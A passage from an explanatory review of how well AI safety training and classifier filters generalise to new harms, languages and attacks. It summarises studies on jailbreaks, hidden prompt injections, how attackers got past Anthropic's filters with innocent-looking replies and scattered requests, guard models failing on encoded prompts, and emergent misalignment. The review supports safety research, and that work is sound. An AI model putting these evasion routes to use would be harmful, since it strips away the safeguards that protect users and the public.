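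| Model | Toxic, before | Toxic, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

The average probably includes English, but one language in 17 can't explain drops this large. The larger models improved less, most likely because the researchers trained only small add-on modules for them, while adjusting all the weights of the two smallest models. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM with add-on modules, it also stayed more toxic than when they adjusted all its weights.

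To find out why the training carried over, Li and colleagues examined the neurons in mGPT's layers, which respond to patterns in the text and, when active, make certain words more likely. Using a toxicity detector trained on English comments, they identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic English prompts and seemed to promote toxic text. Many of the 36 promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. One promoted words for sex and pornography in English, Spanish, French and Russian, among other languages.

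Turning these 36 neurons down in the original model cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made harmless sentences obscene in Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO on English, the 36 neurons were less active in every language. Because many languages share these neurons, training that suppresses them in one language also suppresses them in the others.

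Transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's original training data. The researchers also measured how well each language aligned with English inside the model by testing whether they could match sentences to their English translations using the model's internal representations. Toxicity fell more in languages that aligned better, with a correlation of 0.73 for mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 for three other models. Developers could use this test to guess which languages need their own training data. But Perspective API covers only fairly well-resourced languages, so the experiment excluded those where transfer is probably weakest.

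The transfer may also be specific to offensive wording. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which training to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly to other languages, in one case even to Chinese. Many of the 36 neurons promote recognisably offensive or sexual words, and suppressing them would do little to stop a polite reply such as "Yeah, they all are" in any language.

The experiment also had no version trained only on the non-toxic continuations. The models learned from negative examples, and the effect carried over to new languages, but we don't know whether good examples alone would have done the same. Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which ordinary training on good examples transferred poorly between languages, but that work used a different kind of model and was about rewriting toxic sentences, so it is a weak substitute for the missing comparison.

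### A shared signal for harm

The neurons in mGPT explain transfer between languages, where the same harm is expressed in different words. Transfer from harassment to chemical weapons needs a more general explanation. One candidate is an internal signal that different kinds of harm share.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They identified weights that mattered for producing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, and removed them by setting them to zero. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers stopped the model from refusing. Removing weights identified from one kind of harm also affected others. For example, removing those for malware made the models much worse at producing hate speech. The weights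 for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

The shared part isn't everything, as Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. For 11 kinds of harm, they paired harmful requests with harmless ones on similar lines, such as growing illegal cannabis and growing tomatoes. The average difference between a model's internal states for the two gave a direction $v_c$ for each kind of harm. Pairs from all the categories together gave a general harm direction $v_g$. Subtracting the general part from each specific direction leaves a residual:

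$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

where $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, if the general direction is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (3, 2), the residual is (0, 2).

If all harms shared a single signal, a residual would contain nothing harmful. To test this, Park and colleagues added each residual to a model's internal states while it processed a harmless instruction, then asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the answer to yes most often in all three models. Those for physical harm, privacy violations and a few others had a smaller effect, and the rest, including fraud and malware, had little or none.

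Hateful content therefore seems to have its own signal. A chatbot that learns about harm only from other categories might miss that signal, and one that learns only from harassment might rely on it too much. Such over-reliance could explain the harassment-only copies' weaker results on chemical and biological requests, though this is a guess that combines findings from different models.

The residuals also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, so they aren't independent of it. A model can also judge an instruction harmful without refusing it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made the model refuse only 1% of them.

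### A character the model adopts

The other possible explanation is that the model learns to act as a particular character. Language models learn from text by many kinds of people. According to the persona selection model, a hypothesis that researchers at Anthropic set out in February 2026, later training mostly brings out one of the many characters a model can already imitate. If a model learns to refuse harassment as a decent person would, it may also refuse to help with poison, because the same person would. In the well-known reverse effect, emergent misalignment, training on something as narrow as bad medical advice can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

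Del Pinal and colleagues tested the idea with 360 statements about ethics, none of which resembled the training requests. After training on harassment alone, the deontological copy gave the duty-based answer to 96% of the statements about duty, compared with 63% for the source model and 32% for the consequentialist copy. The consequentialist copy agreed with 84% of the utilitarian statements, and the deontological copy agreed with 35%. The researchers conclude that narrow training elicits a specific ethical persona and not just a generic good assistant.

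A simpler explanation is that the copies learned the vocabulary of their training replies. The deontological reply about the co-worker's reputation contains the phrase "categorical moral prohibitions", and a model that has imitated 500 such replies may well agree with any statement worded like them.

The link between shifts in ethical views and safety is also inconsistent. On chemical and biological requests, the two copies whose ethical views shifted most were also the safest. But on misinformation, the safest was the virtuous copy, which endorsed 91% of the virtue statements, about the same as the source model's 93%. Because the source model's figure had little room to rise, the misinformation result neither supports nor refutes the link.

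Both explanations may be partly right. Orgad and colleagues also found small sets of weights that contribute to emergent misalignment, and these too were largely shared between subjects such as medical and financial advice. But removing the weights behind harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment, so a model's general character and its ability to produce harmful text seem to depend on different weights. Neither explanation requires negative examples, since good replies can bring out a character and can presumably also teach a model to react to a shared signal for harm.

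### Do negative examples add anything on a new kind of harm?

The direct test would be to train the same model with and without negative examples, then compare both versions on a kind of harm missing from the training data. No study found so far does this. Of the experiments described earlier, Safe Unlearning added the penalty and tested the model on new questions, and UniDetox tested on hateful remarks about new groups, but neither held out a whole kind of harm.

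Kumar and colleagues compared harms that were common in training with harms that were rare but not absent. They applied DPO to three models with their safeguards removed, then sorted the test requests by how common each kind of harm had been in the training data. 16.5% of replies were harmful for well-covered kinds, compared with 29.7% for kinds that each made up less than 5% of the data. So training on negative examples also works less well where there is little data. The study did not include a version trained on good replies alone.

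The same pairs worked much better in a different order. Kumar and colleagues started with pairs where the untrained model's own answer was already close to the safe reply, moved on to harder ones in three stages, and updated the reference model after each stage. Harmful replies fell by about three-quarters, to 4.4% on the well-covered kinds of harm and 7.5% on the rare ones, with almost no over-refusal. DPO's results on unfamiliar harms therefore depend a lot on how researchers run it.

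Other studies do compare the two kinds of training, but on new styles of prompt or on familiar harms, and their results are mixed. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) took its training data from one jailbreak collection and tested on other prompt styles. It reports that DPO beat imitation of good answers in only one of four settings. In another, DPO lowered the success rate of attacks by three percentage points, while imitation lowered it by 26. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that a small Portuguese model trained with DPO refused none of 16 new harmful requests, despite near-perfect scores in training.

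In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which concerns Hausa, negative examples helped in a different way, mainly by showing the model when not to refuse. After imitation alone, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The main benefit was the same for BlenderBot 3x, which became less evasive after training on negative examples.

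One study hints indirectly that training a model on rejected answers changes more than its habit of refusing. Orgad and colleagues examined OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of its training. After the stage that used only good answers, they could selectively reduce harmful output only by relying on the model's habit of refusing. From the DPO stage onwards, when rejected answers were added, they could do so without that habit. But DPO also came later and used different data, so the rejected answers may not be the cause.

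The missing experiment would take little extra work, because Del Pinal and colleagues' method already produces a harmful first answer to every training request and then discards it. Pairing each discarded answer with its rewritten version would give DPO a negative example for all 500 requests, and the held-out categories are already in place. The same pairs could train a classifier filter, which would be a strong alternative. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a filter trained without four of its 14 risk topics did notably worse on only one of those four, copyright, where its accuracy fell to 62.2%.

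## How classifier filters perform on datasets they were not trained on

The two classifiers used as filters for the BlenderBot chatbots scored much lower on conversations from a new source. But both classifiers are old and small, and each result comes from a single change of dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the same kind of drop across many datasets, using classifiers built on more recent models.

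Fomin works at Zenity, a security company that may have an interest in showing that existing safeguards fall short. But the main result shows weaknesses in Fomin's own classifiers, and the code is public.

### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions that attackers hide in emails or other documents an assistant will read. The rest are mostly office emails and everyday questions. Few of the prompts are insults, so the results are better evidence about filters in general than about how filters handle toxic conversation.

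Fomin classified prompts with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations, recorded at the end of the user's message. The simplest classifier that Zou and colleagues compared with circuit breakers was also linear.

The main measure is AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. Suppose two malicious prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The malicious prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the score threshold that developers have to set for blocking messages.

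Suppose we have three datasets: forum insults in lower case, polite office emails, and messages from a chat app, some of them abusive. In ordinary testing, we train on four-fifths of each dataset and test on the rest. A classifier can do well on the first two by learning that lower case means toxic and "Dear" means harmless. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, we train on the forum and the emails and test on the chat app, where neither rule works. We then repeat this, leaving out each of the other two datasets in turn.

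Fomin tested probes on datasets left out of their training, using 17 datasets after merging two similar ones. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary testing and 0.912 on the left-out datasets, which means the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. All four models showed a gap between the two tests.

| Model | AUC, ordinary testing | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
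|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Results on individual datasets varied more. The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets that came with an official test set. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

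| Dataset | New examples, same source | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions (Jayavibhav) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Password extraction (Mosscap) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jailbreaks and role play (Qualifire) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Office emails (Enron) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Overridden instructions (Deepset) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Manipulated context (SafeGuard) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

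Neither ordinary testing nor results from another model predicted which datasets the probes would do poorly on. When one collection of hidden instructions was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in it, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Some of the drop in AUC may come from differences in how the classifiers scale their scores. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so they have no AUC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds. Each round uses a different classifier, and if one tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The scales clearly did differ, because the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. These differences are still a problem for developers, who have to set a threshold before the unfamiliar messages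 arrive.

Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, leaving out the rest of the category lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so training on other datasets in the same category helped little with a new one.

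### Dataset shortcuts

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because it reveals which dataset a prompt came from, such as the lowercase text in the forum insults. If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a classifier can label them all correctly just by identifying the dataset. Identifying the dataset is also easy, since a separate linear classifier did so correctly from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time.

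To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features people can interpret, such as one that responds to toxic role play. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight with dataset $i$ left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight drops from 4 to 1 when one dataset is removed from the training data, its retention is at most 0.25, and most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The analysis covered only these two models, and the results depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share of shortcuts is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of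 0.7.

Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier barely changed its score, so Fomin doesn't attribute the drop on unseen datasets to them. Other features seem to carry the same information.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Switching off the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
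| Training against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The last row is the most informative. Removing the directions that identify a dataset from the activations raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a collection of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on a collection of hidden instructions. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also help to identify harm. Fomin tuned these remedies only moderately, and a better version of one might still work.

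*CorrectGuard* (2026) adds a second model that predicts when a filter is wrong. Tests again left out one dataset at a time. The versions that learned from examples in their prompt were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming the filter was always right. This gain was generally smaller when the filter was more accurate. With a yes-or-no filter, a developer could in principle reverse the decisions that the second model predicts are wrong.

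### Guard models on 145 new prompts

Developers who don't want to train their own filter can download a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label messages safe or unsafe. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. The table gives the accuracy of six of the ten.

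| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Young suspects, but can't prove, that some of the models had seen the public prompts in training. If so, the results in the first column would partly reflect memorization.

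Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell least, by 6.5 points, followed by LlamaGuard 3 1B, by 9.9. Young recommends considering both where new attacks are likely. But neither performed well to begin with, and a small drop does not show that a filter is accurate, since random guessing would show no drop. Across all the prompts, the Granite model missed half of the harmful ones and failed to pass about a third of the benign ones.

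Benign prompts make up nearly 40% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. This change lowers the accuracy of a model like LlamaGuard 3 8B, which lets most prompts through. Overall, it handled 97.3% of benign prompts correctly but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. The totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 20% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the smaller share of benign prompts. The same calculation shows a real decline for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

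Even that figure depends on what Young counted as harmful. The published examples of new prompts include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a grieving customer's request for a late refund. Young appears to count a guard model as wrong if it lets these through, though most people would want it to. Young also acknowledges that the prompts may favour styles of attack that were expected to succeed. These flaws are a bigger problem than the test set's small size, because 145 prompts give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

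In Fomin's study, LlamaGuard 3 8B caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, which disguise the harm. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of benign prompts. Most of the harmful prompts in Young's public set were jailbreaks, which probably explains the model's low score there. Newer guard models have the same weakness. In *TRACE* (2026), PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. But when attackers encoded their prompts, its F1 score for judging the chatbot's final replies was only 29.9 out of 100.

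Classifier filters may do poorly on new datasets partly because a single model has to recognise every danger. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on 32,460 human-labelled samples covering 15 kinds of unsafe content. They found that different threats need different decision boundaries, which are hard to fit into one model. Their own system sends each message to a specialist model, and it generalised better to data from outside the training domain.

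### Filters trained from written rules

Filters perform best when developers target a narrow danger and generate as much training data as they need. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons.

The team starts with a constitution, meaning a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. The rules for chemical weapons permit explaining school chemistry and forbid helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers about both permitted and forbidden subjects. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and inserts them into known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

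This procedure probably reduces dataset shortcuts, because the same model writes both the harmful and harmless examples, so style is a weaker clue to the label. The extra pool of harmless text could reintroduce some of these shortcuts.

The researchers train two classifiers on this data, one that reads the user's message and one that reads the chatbot's reply as it appears. The second estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, so it can stop a reply before it is finished.

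Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours in total trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

An improved version of the filters used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted subjects. The team tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques that were not in the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them with its trained refusals alone, and over 95% with the filters. The filters raised the refusal rate for real users' messages by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and increased the compute needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

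The held-out jailbreak attempts all concerned chemical weapons, which the constitution covered in detail. The test therefore measures how well the classifiers catch new disguises for a familiar harm, but it does not test them on harms the rules leave out. The researchers also set the blocking thresholds using their collection of jailbreak attempts, which may have included the held-out ones.

In a test on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the message filter cut this to 2%, and using both filters cut it to 0.5%.

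The filters did much better than the chatbot's safety training, but the difference can't be attributed to the method alone. The safety training had to cover every kind of harm, while the filters specialised in one and had their own training data. The filters tested were also the prototypes that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, although the improved method did even better, with false refusals of about 1.7%.

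In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on successful attacks to remove the harmful behaviour. The improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, which is partly why they turned to filters. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this finding.

Filters are also easier to update. If a new danger appears, developers can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the filter without changing the chatbot's weights. They don't have to check whether the update has damaged the chatbot's other abilities, as RepBend seems to have damaged Llama's ability to do mathematics.

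### Reading the reply together with the message

The first constitutional classifiers read each reply without the question that prompted it. Attackers could fool them, like any filter that works this way, by getting the chatbot to answer in language that looked innocent on its own. They could also get past the input filter by scattering parts of a request through harmless-looking material.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads the reply together with the conversation. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter classifier in front. In the final system, that first classifier was a linear probe that read the chatbot's own activations and needed almost no extra compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decided the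 outcome. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the general idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first step rejected most candidates.

Anthropic again paid people to attack each version. The table shows the number of serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
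|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a combined score | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, and refusing one message in 2,000 is a small burden on users. The differences in robustness are less certain. Attackers found only one serious weakness in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but would still have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between rounds.

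The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is why combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. But a probe only works with the chatbot whose activations it was trained on, so developers have to train a new one whenever they change the chatbot.

Both studies use probes, but these results are compatible with Fomin's because their tests differed. Anthropic trained its probe on many forms of one subject and tested it on new attacks within that subject, while Fomin's probes were tested on whole datasets they had not been trained on. A developer could write a rule against agreeing with hateful remarks and generate conversations to match, but the Anthropic studies didn't test filters on toxic chat.

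### Trained refusals and filters in current products

Leading developers now use both approaches. OpenAI describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later detection of misuse. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

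OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains some of the best recent evidence that safety training generalises to new attacks. OpenAI tested the model without its production filters on fixed jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacking model that had generated none of the training data. A harder test used attackers that adapt over several turns. These attackers were also absent from training and quite different from those used in it. Astra resisted attacks better than its predecessors in both tests.

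The fixed prompts make the improvement look larger than it is, because OpenAI designed them to defeat earlier models. They also cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, which are not new subjects for its safety training. The card doesn't separate the effect of negative examples from the rest of that training. OpenAI still adds classifiers in production and expects them to make jailbreaks much harder.

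Anthropic releases one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says that when the cybersecurity classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This is the two-stage system of 2020 with a capable chatbot in place of the stock reply. A false alarm matters much less to users because they still get a real answer.

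Classifier filters can be intrusive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the trigger rate of Anthropic's classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with Claude Opus 5. The classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on that benchmark.

### Would a chatbot learn the same shortcuts?

Fomin's probes used the activations of ordinary chatbots to identify which dataset a prompt came from. The chatbot therefore already has the information it would need to take the same shortcut, and safety training on these prompts could teach it to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak collection. Something like this seems to have happened in 2020, when the model with safety baked in from scratch changed the subject in response to almost everything from Reddit. OpenAI also warns in its GPT-5 system card that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a user's intent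 is obscured.

A classifier learns only a yes or no for each prompt, and it may be able to predict that answer just by recognizing which dataset the prompt came from. Learning to write replies should offer some protection against this shortcut. A chatbot that learns to answer the remark about the new colleague with a sentence about that colleague has to use the content of the message to predict the words. But if every safe reply in the training data is the same stock refusal, the chatbot again learns little more than a yes or no.

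Negative examples don't remove the shortcut by themselves. The source of a prompt can still predict which reply is better across many preference pairs, even though both replies in each pair follow the same prompt. For example, the refusal may be better for every prompt from a jailbreak collection, and the helpful answer better for every prompt from a set of everyday questions. A chatbot could then satisfy every pair by refusing whatever looks like the jailbreak collection and answering everything else.

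The training data needs harmful and harmless prompts from the same source to break the shortcut. The BlenderBot 3x team had such data when it penalised stock replies in safe conversations from the same deployment, as did López-Ávila and colleagues when they paired harmful and harmless political requests on the same subject. A classifier could train on the same mixture, so this remedy gives neither approach an advantage.

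The circuit-breaker experiment is still the closest thing to a direct comparison. In it, retraining the chatbot worked somewhat better on average than classifiers trained on the same examples. The experiment didn't leave out one dataset at a time, so it can't show which of the two methods relied more on shortcuts. Testing that would mean fine-tuning a chatbot 17 times, once for each of Fomin's rounds, which would take a lot of compute for a large model but is feasible for one with 8 billion parameters.

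## When negative examples teach the wrong lesson

Training on negative examples can make a chatbot less safe, or safe but unhelpful. The clearest demonstrations involve computer code and requests for dangerous help, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. But these failures come from how the training works, so they probably occur with toxic conversation too.

### Warnings inside the text

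A natural way to mark an example as bad is to write a warning next to it. Enkhbayar (2025) tested this in *Learning from Negative Examples* by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with material about security holes.

The study used training data with four levels of exposure to security holes. The first and most direct level presented insecure code as correct. The second included warnings with the insecure code, such as "DO NOT USE". The third described security holes in prose, without any code, and the fourth only mentioned them in passing, for example in stories about hackers. The models then wrote code for tasks where such holes are common, such as database queries.

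| Added training data | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code shown as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

The rates for insecure code are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each probably comes from 30 outputs. If so, the warnings made a difference of two outputs, 23 against 25. Thirty outputs are too few to show that warnings have no effect, but the jump from 5 to 23 is far too large to be chance. The smaller differences in the table could easily be chance.

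The loss function explains most of this. Ordinary training raises the probability of everything in the training text. If a request $x$ is followed by a warning $w$ and then by insecure code $c$, the loss is

$$-\log p(w \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, w)$$

Training lowers the loss by making the model more likely to write the warning and more likely to follow it with the insecure code. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of writing the warning and a 20% chance of then writing the code, which gives a 0.2% chance of both. If training raises these to 80% and 90%, the chance of both becomes 72%. This fits the table, where every output from the model trained on warnings contained a warning.

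Without a negative term in the loss, a training document that reads "Never answer like this: 'Yeah, they all are'" is a positive example of the whole sentence, including the bad reply. Unlikelihood training adds such a term and keeps the label outside the text, so training makes the labeled text less likely. Enkhbayar used no penalty term, so the study is a caution about training data and not evidence against contrastive training.

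### When a frame does help

Text around a bad example can still be useful if the model ties the bad behavior to that text and the text is later removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without the instruction, the finished model showed none of the malice that such training can cause in unrelated conversations. The instruction "You are evil" brought the malice back, and "You write secure code" also did to some degree.

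The model had learned to misbehave when told to, so the developers could stop telling it to. Enkhbayar's warnings may also have become a condition for misbehaving, but the model generated them itself, so the condition was met every time.

A separate paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), finds that an instruction protects better the more strongly it elicits the bad behaviour before training. Suppose a model told to write insecure code does so with probability 0.9. The loss on an insecure example is then 0.11, and training has little left to change. If a warning against insecure code lowers that probability to 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and training has to change the model much more. By this reasoning, a warning is a particularly poor instruction to pair with negative examples.

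Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on documents written as if a false claim were true. When the documents carried disclaimers saying they were false, the model's belief weakened only if the claim was egregiously wrong, such as a false law of gravity.

### Undoing the damage

Enkhbayar found a fix, but it has to be applied during training. Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder on another small model, Gemma-2-2B, to identify internal features that were active when the model wrote insecure code. Setting four of them to zero while the model was in use did not help, and 88% of outputs were still insecure. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model has to find other routes through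 its network and learns not to depend on those features.

Enkhbayar also concludes that models fail to distinguish describing a security hole from creating one, because the same features were active with and without a warning. But the model was writing insecure code in both cases, so we would expect the same features to be active. A better test would compare insecure code with a prose description of it.

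Prompts are a less convincing fix. Safety instructions had no effect, while telling the model that its training might be compromised brought insecure code down to 0%. But the only starting rate given for these tests is 7%, which left little room for improvement. When Slocum and colleagues similarly told their 70-billion-parameter model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, it still asserted most of the false claims.

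### How both replies can lose probability

DPO's loss includes a negative term, but it rewards only a wider gap between the preferred and rejected replies, so both can become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and show that the lost probability can shift to a reply that means the opposite of the preferred one.

Suppose a user asks whether everyone from a new colleague's country is an idiot, and the training data ranks the answer "No" above "Never". A language model scores each word by multiplying its internal state by a list of numbers for that word. Suppose one of these numbers measures agreement and is −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", while all the other numbers are the same for "No" and "Never".

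To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". That is −1 − (−2) = 1, which points towards agreement. A step of size 1 then changes each word's score by the word's own number:

| Answer | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" (rejected) | −2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| "No" (preferred) | −1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
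| "Yes" (unsafe) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

"No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now more than five times as likely. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, so the training appears to be going well, but the chance of agreeing with the bigot has risen from 10% to 51%. The main cause is that the difference between two nearly identical replies can point in a direction unrelated to what makes either one good. The example shows this even though it ignores changes to the numbers that represent each word, which training also adjusts.

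The researchers saw this in real models trained on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gain went to other spellings of the same word, such as "yes".

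### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same thing can happen with whole replies. The team took two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more of them. Each chatbot wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer. The team preferred refusals to answers and used a reward model to choose between replies with the same label. It then trained each chatbot on its own pairs with DPO.

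The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop was similar on new requests. The usual trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't explain this, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the requests, both replies in the pair were refusals, like "No" and "Never", so the "negative example" was only a slightly worse refusal. Training only on pairs in which both answers were harmful had the same effect.

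To find the pairs responsible, the researchers devised a similarity score. They add up the model's internal states over all the words of the preferred reply to get $H^+$, do the same for the rejected reply to get $H^-$, and compute

$$H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

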